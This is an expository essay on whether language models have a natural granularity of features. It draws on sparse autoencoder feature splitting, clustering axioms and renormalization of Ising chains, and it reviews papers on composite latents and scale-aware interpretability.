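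*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) reports that k-means violates consistency even when k is fixed. Its partition stays the same when only the distances between clusters grow, but it can change when distances within clusters shrink. For instance, if a large cluster contracts into two tight clumps, giving each clump its own centre and merging a small neighbouring cluster with one of them may produce a lower total squared distance. Since k-means is among the most widely used clustering methods, this is at least as much a reason to doubt the consistency requirement as to doubt k-means.

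In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem. They apply his three conditions to measures that score a given partition, rather than to methods that must return the best one. Consistency then requires only that a partition's score not fall when its groups become tighter and farther apart. Another partition's score may rise even more, as when the change gathers six clusters into three obvious ones. All three conditions are compatible when applied to measures in this way.

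One of their measures, the *weakest link*, works well on the eight points. For each pair of points in the same cluster, it considers the chains of steps that connect them through other points in the cluster, and uses the chain whose longest step is shortest. The score is the largest such step across all pairs in all clusters, divided by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower scores are better. In the first set, the division into two groups scores 9/89, or about 0.10, and the division into four pairs scores 1/9, or about 0.11. Divisions into three, five, six or seven clusters all score at least 1, as do all divisions of the evenly spaced points. An analyst can therefore use the measure to find both levels in the first set and none in the second without supplying k. But an analyst who took only the lowest score would report two clusters and miss the four pairs because of a difference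 of 0.01.

Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, propose a different repair. They choose the number of clusters, k, for which the error with k − 1 clusters divided by the error with k clusters is largest, and they require consistency only when this k stays the same. Single linkage always meets the revised conditions. k-means meets them when the clusters are of similar size and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own.

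Both natural divisions of the first eight-point set easily pass that test, with ratios of at least 17 for the two groups and 19 for the four pairs, so the number of clusters need not be unique even when the clusters are very well separated. The procedure returns two clusters for this set. It also returns two for the evenly spaced points, where the largest ratio is only 4.2, because its rules do not allow an answer of one cluster. The analyst therefore learns little from such a number without comparing it with the result for data that have no groups.

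Kleinberg's theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because they do not produce partitions, but SAEs also give up some of his conditions. Fixing the dictionary size gives up richness, as fixing k does. Fixing λ also gives up scale invariance. If every activation doubles, the amounts double too, so the reconstruction error quadruples while the sparsity penalty only doubles. This has the same effect on the solution as halving λ. The value of λ therefore sets a resolution in the units of the activations. Rescaling all activations to a standard size removes the dependence on units, but the analyst still has to choose λ.

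Consistency is a doubtful requirement for features. Suppose that during training, a network's single loose group for base64 letters and digits splits into two tight groups, one for letters and one for digits. A good method should report the change, but consistency would forbid it. The theorem shows that a method must get its resolution from some setting or rule that breaks one of the three conditions, but the network may still have a resolution of its own that a method could recover with such a rule.

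### Clusters for a purpose

Hennig argues that the number of clusters can remain open even when the analyst knows everything about the data. In his example, points come from five overlapping Gaussian distributions. Two of the five share a centre, so the combined distribution has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have no deep valley between them, so there are only three separate regions of high density. Someone could defend five, four or three as the number of clusters. Running k-means with k set to 5 gives another division, which does not match the five original distributions. The distribution is known exactly, so the differences come from asking different questions and not from errors in estimation.

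Another difficulty with counting peaks is that data can never rule out extra ones. However large the sample, there are distributions with arbitrarily many more peaks that it could not distinguish from the true one. A claim to have found every feature in a network would face a similar problem, because activations might always contain finer structure too slight to detect. Anyone making such a claim would first have to decide how small a difference counts.

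Hennig argues that the right definition of a cluster depends on what the clusters are for. If one picture is to represent each group in an image database, every member of a group should resemble a central example. A biologist identifying species needs a method other than k-means, which penalizes large distances within a group, because a single species can be spread over a wide area. Biologists also classify at several levels, including subspecies, species and family, so they must specify how similar the members of a group should be. Sociologists can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and different variables produce different classes.

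This does not make clusters arbitrary. Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, which concern structure that exists whatever the researcher wants, from "constructive" aims, which concern useful groupings. Researchers with a realist aim still have to say what kind of structure would count as real, but the data may not contain that structure, and Hennig notes that researchers often learn from the results that they specified the wrong thing.

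In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, two SAEs with different training aims placed very different numbers of latents around one direction. The result fits this account, as the researchers chose the aims but not how many latents each SAE placed there.

The best reply to Hennig is that a network, unlike a collection of plants, uses its own distinctions. Later layers respond to some differences between activations and not to others, which provides a purpose that no analyst chose. One could then count only the distinctions that affect what the network does next.

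This reply leaves the analyst with less freedom, but an analyst who counts only what the network uses must still decide how large an effect has to be to count. For example, for the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, the broad category accounts for most of the effect on the output, and the distinction between letters and digits accounts for a small remainder.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, encountered the problem of scale in groups of latents. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b language model, and recorded which latents were active within the same 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They grouped latents that tended to be active together, and chose the number of groups themselves. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the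 English group mostly divided into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Adding a group split a broad category into narrower ones, much as enlarging a dictionary splits latents.

The groups also matched the directions of the latents far more closely than expected by chance. But a test against chance can't determine the right number of groups, since a coarse grouping and a finer one could both pass it. Li and colleagues do not claim to have found the right number. They compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where researchers can study single neurons, groups of neurons or groups of groups, and it is "not clear a priori" which scale will be most fruitful. They add that feature splitting makes the same question more pressing for SAEs. They leave open whether one scale will prove best. Their question is also about which scale is fruitful to study, and that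 depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain.

### How many clusters finite data can support

A sample of data can limit the number of clusters even if nothing else does. In *How many clusters?*, Still and Bialek treat clustering as a form of compression that replaces each item with the label of its group. If the analyst knows the exact distribution of the data, adding clusters always preserves more detail but compresses the data less, and no number is best. With a finite sample, adding clusters eventually fits random noise in the sample.

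They measure how much the group labels reveal about some other property of the items. If the items were words, for example, the property could be the word that comes next. In a small sample the labels seem more informative than they are, and the excess grows with the number of groups. For a division in which each item belongs to exactly one group, they correct for this as follows:

corrected information = measured information − (K × C) / (2N ln 2)

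Here C is the number of clusters, K is the number of values the property can take, and N is the number of observations. Each added cluster raises the measured information by less than the one before, while the subtracted term rises steadily. The corrected information therefore peaks, or at least levels off, at the largest number of clusters the sample can support.

Still and Bialek tested the method on 50 items, each with observations drawn from one of five distributions and sorted into 100 bins. With 100 observations per item, the correction was about 0.014 bits per cluster, and the method found only four clusters. It found all five at every larger sample size they tried, from 200 observations per item up. It also correctly found a single cluster in data drawn from one Gaussian distribution and in uniformly distributed data, which many methods fail to do.

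A second test used points scattered evenly around a ring, which has no separate groups. Still and Bialek cut the horizontal axis into 50 strips and clustered the strips by the heights of the points in them. The supported number of clusters grew roughly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of points, until N reached a few thousand, and then levelled off at about 25. This limit came from how the researchers divided the axis. Strips at equal distances left and right of the centre contain the same range of heights, so 50 strips should yield 25 clusters.

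Still and Bialek say their method looks for the largest number of clusters that the data can resolve, which equals the true number only if a true number exists and the sample is large enough to show it. The same caution applies to latents. A count that stops growing as the dictionary gets larger, like the one in the small logical networks of *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, is evidence of a definite number of features only if neither the amount of data nor some other setting caused it to stop.

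The limit is also less restrictive for neural networks than for most subjects, because researchers can collect activations for as much text as they have the computing power to process. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on eight billion activations from a single layer. The number of latents that finite data can justify therefore depends mainly on the study, and it rises as the study collects more data.

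The network's own training data are finite too, and no analyst can add to them after training. Apart from accidents it has memorized, a network can have learned only distinctions that those data supported. This suggests a maximum granularity that does not depend on the analyst, but a maximum is not the same as a natural level. For example, the first eight-point set can be divided into at most eight clusters, and its natural levels are at two and four.

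### From the need for a number to the lack of one

Every SAE needs a dictionary size, just as k-means needs a k, but this does not show that a network has no natural number of features. k-means also needs a k for the first eight-point set, which has clear levels at two and four clusters. The need for a k comes from the method, which cannot assign points to centres until someone has chosen how many centres there are.

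Even if a method produces a number of clusters without anyone supplying one, the data may not contain that many groups. For example, the rule that Cohen-Addad and colleagues use gives two clusters for evenly spaced points, and Still and Bialek's method gives about 25 for a ring.

Better evidence comes from how the results change as the dictionary grows. If activations are like the evenly spaced points, the error should fall smoothly and the boundaries between latents should keep moving. If they are like the first set, the error should drop sharply at certain sizes, and the finer groups should fit inside the coarser ones. The existing results are mixed. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing that both merged and split, which resembles moving boundaries. But most latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries of Peng and colleagues persisted in every larger one, which is harder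 to explain if activations fill their space evenly.

A smooth error curve for a whole dictionary would not establish the clustering view. Suppose a hundred copies of the first eight-point set were placed far apart and each stretched by a very different factor. Every copy would have two sharp levels, but the drops in error would come at different total numbers of clusters and blend into a smooth curve. The same could easily happen with a language model's activations, because they cover a huge number of subjects. A better test would be to look for sharp drops within one family of latents at a time. The published counts for base64 come from only three dictionary sizes, which is too few to tell distinct levels from steady growth.

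## The view that several resolutions can be real at once

k-means can divide the first eight-point set into two groups or four pairs, but it solves each problem from scratch. It gives an analyst no way to derive the coarse division from the fine one, or to work out which questions the coarse division can still answer. Physicists have methods that do both for many physical systems, and they call these methods *renormalization*. A physicist chooses a resolution and derives a description at that resolution from a finer one. The choice is free, but the system determines how the descriptions fit together and what each of them leaves out.

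If neural networks resemble such systems, "base64" and "digit in base64" could both be real features of the same network. The coarse feature would be enough for some predictions, but others would require the fine one.

### Removing every second spin

The one-dimensional Ising chain, a simple model of a magnet, shows how renormalization works. Each site on a line has a spin s that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and the coupling K measures how strongly they do so. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

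exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)]

Each aligned pair of neighbours therefore makes an arrangement more likely. The spins are independent when K is zero and form long aligned runs when K is large.

Suppose an analyst cares only about the odd-numbered spins. To *coarse-grain* the chain, the analyst adds up the probabilities for both values of every even-numbered spin. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so adding up its two values gives

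exp[K(s₁ + s₃)] + exp[−K(s₁ + s₃)]

This equals e^(2K) + e^(−2K) when s₁ and s₃ are aligned, and 2 when they are opposed. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make the aligned case e^(2K′) times as likely as the opposed one. Setting the two ratios equal gives e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2, which simplifies to

tanh K′ = tanh² K

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows. The odd-numbered spins thus form an Ising chain of their own, with a weaker coupling. The analyst then *rescales* the chain by taking the distance between the remaining spins as the new unit of length, and can repeat the whole procedure. Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11.

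The correlation length, ξ, stays the same throughout. It measures how far a spin's influence extends along the chain. The average product of two spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r, which equals e^(−r/ξ) if ξ = −1/ln(tanh K). The table gives ξ for four choices of which spins to keep.

| Spins kept | Coupling | Correlation length in new units | Correlation length in original sites |
|---|---|---|---|
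| All | 1.00 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Every second | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.67 |
| Every third | 0.47 | 1.22 | 3.67 |
| Every fourth | 0.35 | 0.92 | 3.67 |

The coupling depends on which spins the analyst chooses to keep, but the correlation length does not. All four descriptions give exactly the same probabilities for any spins they share, so none is more accurate than the others about those spins.

The chain has a finest description, the list of all its spins, so the view that several resolutions are real is compatible with there being smallest units. It is incompatible only with the claim that a coarse description must be an unfinished version of the finest one.

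Coarse-graining can also remove a detail completely. Suppose the couplings along a chain alternate between 1.5 and 0.76. Summing over the possible values of the even-numbered spins gives tanh K′ = tanh 1.5 × tanh 0.76, so every remaining pair of neighbours has the same coupling, 0.66. Someone who saw only the odd-numbered spins could not tell this chain from the uniform one with K = 1. Physicists call a quantity *irrelevant* if it shrinks under repeated coarse-graining and *relevant* if it grows.

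A description that coarse-graining leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. The Ising chain has two, one with independent spins (K = 0) and one with all spins aligned (K infinite). Near K = 0, each step roughly squares the coupling, so a small coupling shrinks and is irrelevant. Near perfect alignment, each step roughly doubles the shortfall, 1 − tanh K, so even a slight tendency to disorder grows and is relevant. Whether a detail matters depends on the chain's coupling and how far the analyst has coarse-grained it.

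### The network's cutoff and the analyst's

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using these ideas to interpret neural networks. The paper is a research agenda that collects related work from physics and machine learning and calls for tools that it leaves to future work. Greenspan and colleagues argue that renormalization suggests useful questions about interpretability methods and ways those methods could fail. They do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

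They distinguish between *implicit* renormalization, which a network performs as it learns and processes data, and *explicit* renormalization, which an analyst performs on the network afterwards. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and textures and edges emerge as the noise falls. The noise level therefore acts as a scale, which the designers built into the training.

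Language models have no such built-in scale. They track topic, speaker and tone over long stretches of text, and grammar and word meaning over short ones, so one candidate for a scale is the length of the stretch. Another ranks the main patterns of variation in a network's activations from strongest to weakest. Greenspan and colleagues point out that these two orderings need not agree. They don't expect a single correct scheme for implicit renormalization, and they consider how the different scales relate to be a core problem.

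SAEs are among their examples of explicit renormalization. As the dictionary grows, a latent for scientists might split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as a finer description in physics distinguishes things that a coarser one does not.

A *cutoff* is the finest level of detail that a description keeps. Greenspan and colleagues argue that networks and analysts each have one. A network's implicit cutoff results from its finite resources, since a given architecture, dataset and training procedure can capture the structure of the data only down to some level of detail. Finite resources also separately limit how many features the network can compute. An analyst's tool sets an explicit cutoff, for example through the dictionary size or sparsity of an SAE.

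They propose that the analyst's explicit cutoff can be coarser than the network's implicit one, but should not divide the network's activity more finely than the structure the network has learned. On this account, a dictionary can be too large even if each new latent improves the reconstruction.

The proposal assumes that what a network has learned reflects a hierarchy of features along some scale natural to the model, an assumption that Greenspan and colleagues present as a conjecture. Their evidence is indirect. When researchers rank the patterns in a network's activity by strength, they often find points where strength drops suddenly from one pattern to the next, and many directions in which activations barely vary. A sudden drop suggests a natural place to stop, like the drops in k-means error for the first eight-point set. But a direction with little variation can still affect later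 layers, and Greenspan and colleagues say that such patterns probably capture only part of the hierarchy in the data.

They also warn against treating dictionary size itself as the scale. It is a setting that affects which features an SAE finds, and they think any single natural scale would probably combine several of the quantities that researchers can now measure. A series of ever larger dictionaries is therefore not yet a renormalization procedure. In the Ising chain, an exact rule turns each description into the next one. Nobody has such a rule for the latents of one dictionary and those of another, because each dictionary comes from a separate training run. (Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several dictionary sizes together, are a partial exception.)

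### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues propose *separation of scales* as the condition for a coarse description of a network to count as real. An analyst first chooses an observable, meaning some measurable behaviour of the network, and an acceptable error ε. The scales are separate if changes to the discarded details, with the coarse description held fixed, cannot alter the observable by more than ε.

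For example, the base64 latents for letters and for digits differ mainly in how much weight they give to further digits. This difference matters if the observable is the probability that the next token is a digit, but it may have little effect on the probability that the next token continues the base64 string, and a single base64 feature may be enough for that observable. The same network can thus have one base64 feature for one purpose and two for another, and both counts would reflect facts about how it works.

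Many coarse-grainings fail this condition. The Ising chain is an unusually easy case. On a two-dimensional grid, removing some of the spins leaves a description that is exact but contains couplings between distant spins. Deleting those couplings makes the description simple again, but its predictions are no longer exact. Greenspan and colleagues use this case to show that a valid coarse-graining can still be a poor one.

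In a network, an analyst could test for separation by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking that the observable stays within the limit. Such tests can refute a claimed bound but can't prove it, because nobody may have tried the most damaging disturbance. Greenspan and colleagues want bounds that hold in the worst case because they worry that dangerous behaviour could depend on details that have little effect on average error. They expect the first proofs of such bounds to cover only simple models under restricted conditions. They also recommend training networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy, so that researchers can check whether a method recovers it.

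If a test fails, the network may still have separate scales. The analyst may have coarse-grained in the wrong order, set the cutoff at the wrong level, or misjudged how much detail the computation needs. The network may also have what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. These possible explanations make the agenda hard to refute. Even if repeated failures showed that one method does not work, a better one could still exist.

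Even if the test succeeded, the analyst would still have to choose the error limit ε. Almost any description meets a loose limit, and only the finest meets a very strict one. A level looks natural when a wide range of limits leads to the same description. In the first eight-point set, two clusters are the fewest that meet any limit on k-means error from 202 to just under 20,202, and four are the fewest from 2 to just under 102. For the evenly spaced points, the range of limits that favors any given number of clusters from two to six spans a factor of at most 4.2. If a network had wide ranges like those of the first set, two analysts with very different standards could find the same features.

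### Interpretation at a given precision

Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the paper's co-authors, made a related argument in an earlier essay, *Dmitry's Koan*. He claims that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

He begins with two absurd extremes. At one, a table of how often each sequence of three or four tokens occurs can account for nearly all the improvement in loss (how badly a model predicts the next token) between an untrained language model and a large modern one. Yet such a table predicts text worse than GPT-1, an early and much smaller OpenAI model, so nobody would accept it as an explanation of the large one. At the other extreme, a perfect explanation would have to include every accident of training and every small error in the network's approximations.

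Vaintrob argues that an analyst who tries to avoid both extremes by explaining everything that improves the network's predictions is still attempting too much. Networks seem to use only a fraction of their parameters for general rules, which leaves room to memorize individual training examples, and each memorized example lowers the training loss slightly. Counting only what helps on new text would exclude these cases but not others. In his example, fans have posted a passage from Jane Austen-inspired fan fiction about cat pirates a few dozen times online. Copies will probably appear in both the training data and the test data, so memorizing the passage helps on the test too. Cases range continuously from a passage like this to a general mechanism, such as one for Python comments, and an analyst has to decide where to stop.

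This argument counts against a sharp lower limit on how fine a language model's features can be, but it does not rule out natural levels at coarser resolutions. If useful behaviours become steadily rarer and more specific, ever larger dictionaries could keep revealing real features, as they did for Bricken and colleagues.

To make the choice of precision less arbitrary, Vaintrob suggests a *natural scale* for each model, equal to the difference in loss between that model and a much better one. For Anthropic's Claude 2 he would use

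L(Claude 2) − L(Claude 5)

where L is the loss and Claude 5, hypothetical when he wrote, approximates a perfect predictor. A behaviour would count as general if it survived when an analyst made Claude 2 worse by about this amount. The natural scale does not depend on the settings of any interpretability tool, which makes it a candidate for an intrinsic resolution. But it is a single number for a whole model, and the right precision for base64 might be quite different from the right precision for San Francisco.

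Vaintrob's *natural degradation* aims to make a model worse by removing memorized behaviours before general ones, whereas most other methods would damage both alike. The analyst chooses a target loss and looks for a random set of weights near the trained ones that has this loss, alternating ordinary training steps, which lower the loss, with small random changes to the weights. A memorized passage requires many precisely set weights and lowers the loss very little, so few nearby settings preserve it and random changes soon destroy it. A general mechanism lowers the loss much more relative to the information it takes up, so it should survive longer. Vaintrob prefers this method to using saved copies from earlier in training because networks often learn less general behaviours before more general ones.

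The method could help show whether features have an order from coarse to fine that does not come from a dictionary. An analyst could degrade a language model in stages and train an SAE with the same settings at each stage. If the distinction between letters and digits in base64 disappeared after a small rise in loss, while the category of base64 survived a much larger rise, the order would come from the network's weights. If all the base64 latents faded together, the analyst would have little reason to call one more basic than another.

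The essay suggests several experiments on degraded models but reports no results from them. Vaintrob also acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. Fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular uses, changes the loss unpredictably, and some models can lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their top predictions. He thinks other measures of scale will probably work better in many contexts, but he is more confident that researchers should state the precision at which a result holds.

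### No obvious distance and no obvious regulator

An analyst who removes every second spin from an Ising chain already knows which spins are neighbours. The neurons in a layer have no such neighbours, because swapping any two of them, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. Directions in activation space have angles between them, but two features separated by a small angle need not interact.

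A field theorist raised a second difficulty in the comments on *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier essay that Greenspan co-wrote. Calculations in quantum field theory often give infinite answers if they include arbitrarily high energies, which correspond to arbitrarily fine detail. Physicists therefore introduce a *regulator*, a rule that limits fine detail, usually by leaving out energies above some cutoff. They then adjust the theory's constants to match measurements, so that predictions no longer depend on the cutoff. They can justify the regulator because they expect the theory to hold only at low energies. The commenter asked what the regulator would be in interpretability, and what would justify it.

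The replies accepted that this was a central problem. One said that a lattice can serve as a regulator, as the sites of the Ising chain do, and that its sites can be grouped in many ways. Some theoretical work treats each layer of a network as a coarse-graining step that turns one distribution of neuron values into another. A second reply named two candidate cutoffs, one based on the ratio of a network's depth to its width and the other on the distribution of its data, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how they fit together. The essay lists the meaning of "local" and the natural cutoff among its open questions, and calls its research suggestions "wildly speculative".

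In the 2026 agenda, Greenspan and colleagues suggest that what counts as near could depend on the setting. Examples include neighbouring tokens in a text, related items in a dataset, and inputs that a network treats alike. They add that a fairly wide range of such choices works in physics, because many schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. For example, one way of smoothing a two-dimensional Ising model involves only nearby parts in one mathematical description and distant parts in an equivalent one, but it gives consistent results in both.

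In the Ising chain, keeping every second spin provably gives the same correlation length as keeping every third. Whether different ways of coarse-graining a network would also agree is unknown. Evidence for this would be that two quite different methods find the same levels. Greenspan and colleagues grant that networks may not have the fixed points that make different schemes agree in physics. They also say that rescaling would have to follow principles that are still unknown, since a network has no physical units of length or energy.

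Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux* questioned whether anything inside a network can distinguish noise from what matters. The obvious test, the effect on the next token, counts too much as important. If a model digresses and then returns to the subject, the digression changes many tokens but may not affect anything a user cares about. The same objection applies to the argument that a network's later layers show which distinctions matter.

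Greenspan and colleagues avoid this problem by having the analyst choose the observable and the acceptable error. The analyst still makes a choice, but the network then determines the number of features, which an analyst who sets a dictionary size would choose directly. Hennig's argument that clusters depend on their purpose is compatible with this approach, as long as the purpose is fixed first and the data then determine the clusters.

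### An attempt on a small network

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to construct the missing distance and use it for renormalization in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They studied *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples quickly but starts getting new ones right only much later, and fairly suddenly. Their network had two layers and 500 hidden neurons, and it learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They trained it 30 times, each time on a random half of all possible pairs of numbers. Every run reached 99 per cent accuracy on the other half between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

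To define a distance, they first measured how strongly each pair of neurons interacts. For each neuron they took s, the sum of its squared weights. The coupling between two neurons is the second derivative of the loss with respect to their values of s, so it measures how far the effect of changing one depends on the other. It is large when two neurons respond to the same inputs and contribute to the same outputs. The researchers then arranged the neurons in a line that puts strongly coupled neurons close together. They did this by choosing a number vᵢ for each neuron so as to minimize

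Σ |Jᵢⱼ| (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between neurons i and j, the sum runs over all pairs, and a further condition prevents the numbers from all being equal. Sorting the neurons by these numbers gives each one a position.

The block rule merges neighbours along this line in pairs, which reduces 500 neurons to 250 blocks. A block's s is the average of its two neurons' values, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members. Chen and colleagues summarized all the couplings with two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbours and the average strength between next-nearest neighbours. They computed both before and after merging for 65 combinations of training epoch and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. They then used a linear fit to measure how differences between networks change when neurons merge. The differences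 grew by a factor of 1.57 in one direction, and by a factor of 1.62 with their sign reversed in another.

Chen and colleagues used these two factors and standard formulas to derive five exponents that describe how various quantities should change near the transition. They also estimated each exponent without merging any neurons, for example from how much the 30 runs differed from one another. The two estimates of each exponent differed by 1.2 to 9.7 per cent. The exponent for the correlation length was 1.444 when calculated from the merged neurons and 1.400 when estimated from the spread of transition times in networks that used seven different divisors.

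The agreement is striking, but the five predictions are not independent of one another, because the two growth factors determine all of them once the researchers assume that the neurons form a one-dimensional chain. The linear fit also depends on very few networks. Chen and colleagues gave most weight to those nearest the middle of the transition, and by their formula the central combination and its four closest neighbours carry about 97 per cent of the total. They attribute the reversed sign to reducing all the couplings to two numbers, not to anything the network does. They also acknowledge that 30 training runs are not the equilibrium ensemble that the physics assumes.

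The decline in coupling with distance is also weak evidence that the network has neighbours in the physical sense. The researchers arranged the neurons to put strongly coupled ones close together, so some decline is built in. Even so, the closest 2.5 per cent of pairs had an average coupling only 2.1 times that of the most distant 2.5 per cent. In the Ising chain, spins that are not neighbours have no direct coupling. A random arrangement showed no decline, but a stricter control would apply the same sorting method to couplings with no spatial structure.

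The study's most important limitation for the question of granularity is that both directions in its fitted description are relevant, so neither shrinks under coarse-graining. Separation of scales requires fine detail that an analyst can safely ignore, and the study found none. It also merged neurons instead of features, and a pair of neurons need not represent any property of the input. To provide evidence for several real levels of features, a study would have to coarse-grain the features themselves more than once and find that some differences shrink at each step while the chosen predictions stay accurate.

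## Whether feature splitting comes from the network or from the autoencoder's objective

An SAE's training objective could produce finer latents even without finer distinctions in the network. An analyst who infers the network's levels of detail from a series of dictionaries assumes that finer latents reflect such distinctions.

A latent for digits in base64 could appear in a large dictionary for two reasons. On the *merging* explanation, the network has separate features for digits in base64 and letters in base64, and a small dictionary covers both with one latent because it has too few latents to give each its own. On the *composite* explanation, the network has one feature for base64 and another for digits of any kind, and a large dictionary adds a latent for the combination because the training objective penalizes one active latent less than two. As a dictionary grows, it comes closer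 to the network's features if merging causes splitting, but it can move away from them if composites do.

If a small dictionary had merged a fine latent with others, that latent should carry information the small dictionary lacks. If the latent is a composite, it should carry no new information and should break down into latents that smaller dictionaries already contain. Each explanation could be right for some latents.

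### Colours, shapes and the cost of two latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composites with inputs that each combine one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describe every input exactly with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each pair such as "blue square", need only one active.

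If the directions for colours and shapes are at right angles and every colour and shape has strength 1, the standard loss penalizes a total amount of 2 when the six latents represent a blue square. A single "blue square" latent with a direction of length one needs an amount of only √2, or about 1.41, so the nine latents have a lower loss for any positive λ. Composites can also appear one at a time, since an SAE with seven latents can keep the original six and use the seventh for the most common pair.

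Composite latents can therefore keep increasing in number long after every feature has its own latent. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, there are 30 features but 1,000 combinations. An analyst who mistook each combination for a feature would overcount the features by a factor of more than 30.

If the analyst drops the penalty and allows up to two active latents per input, the six latents do as well as the nine. If the limit is one, only the nine can rebuild every activation.

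This case is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that the six simple properties are the network's features. If a later layer treated blue squares differently from other squares and other blue things, "blue square" could be a feature too.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small to find out what larger dictionaries add. They doubled the dictionary size each time, from 768 latents to 98,304, and kept λ the same. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

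Their method, *stitching*, works because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can add a term from one SAE to the output of another. If adding a latent from a large SAE lowers a small SAE's error, the latent supplies information the small SAE had missed, and they call it a *novel latent*. If adding it raises the error, the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice. They call this kind a *reconstruction latent* and use it to replace its counterparts in the small SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

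Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents were sorted by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma.

By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE. On inputs where this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5.

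Novel latents are evidence that composites do not fully explain what larger dictionaries add, because repackaging what a small dictionary already contains would not lower its error. Merging does not fully explain it either, since the smallest SAE left out the "make sure" latent rather than including a coarser version of it.

Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. This would happen if the reconstruction latents were composites, but also if they separated merged features, since a small dictionary may need several imprecise latents to approximate what one precise latent captures. Stronger evidence for composites is that some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled more than one latent in a smaller SAE. A latent that came from splitting a single coarse one should resemble only that one.

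The cosine threshold may cause the method to count some composites as novel. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. With three perpendicular directions the cosine falls to 0.577, so the method would classify the mixture as novel even though it contained nothing new. The drop in error shows that many of the novel latents add information, but the count of 657 could overstate how many.

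### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues then tested directly whether the latents in large dictionaries have parts. They took the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 Small SAEs and trained a second SAE to rebuild those directions, as an ordinary SAE rebuilds activations. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

Many of the resulting parts were easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary small SAE trained on the network's activations. Replacing each part with the most similar latent from an SAE of comparable size and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. A large SAE's latents thus seem to consist partly of a small SAE's latents,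 as the composite explanation predicts.

This is the paper's main evidence against the idea that splitting leads towards atomic features. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance among the directions. A network that stores facts about Einstein has to distinguish him from any other famous German scientist whose name starts with E, and whatever distinguishes him could lie in the other 45 per cent. A meta-SAE would also find shared parts if Einstein had his own feature that pointed in a similar direction to the feature for scientists, as Bricken and colleagues expected of related features.

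Some of the parts look more like associations than components. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In another test, a language model had to pick a latent from five candidates using descriptions of the latent's parts. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough.

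Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They remain unsure whether such a list exists. They give good evidence that latents in large dictionaries can be composites, but they used the standard penalty, which rewards composites. Peng and colleagues instead limited the number of active latents, and found that most latents in a medium-sized dictionary persisted in every larger one.

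### Splits with no finer categories behind them

An SAE can also split a property that has no finer categories. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) gave early evidence of this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, which studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To answer "Mary", the model has to detect that John appears twice. One property it uses is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

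Makelov and colleagues studied a property with only two values. They computed one direction for each value from labelled examples, and these two directions were enough to represent and edit the property. But in one part of the model, SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence split the property among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences, the sets barely overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them.

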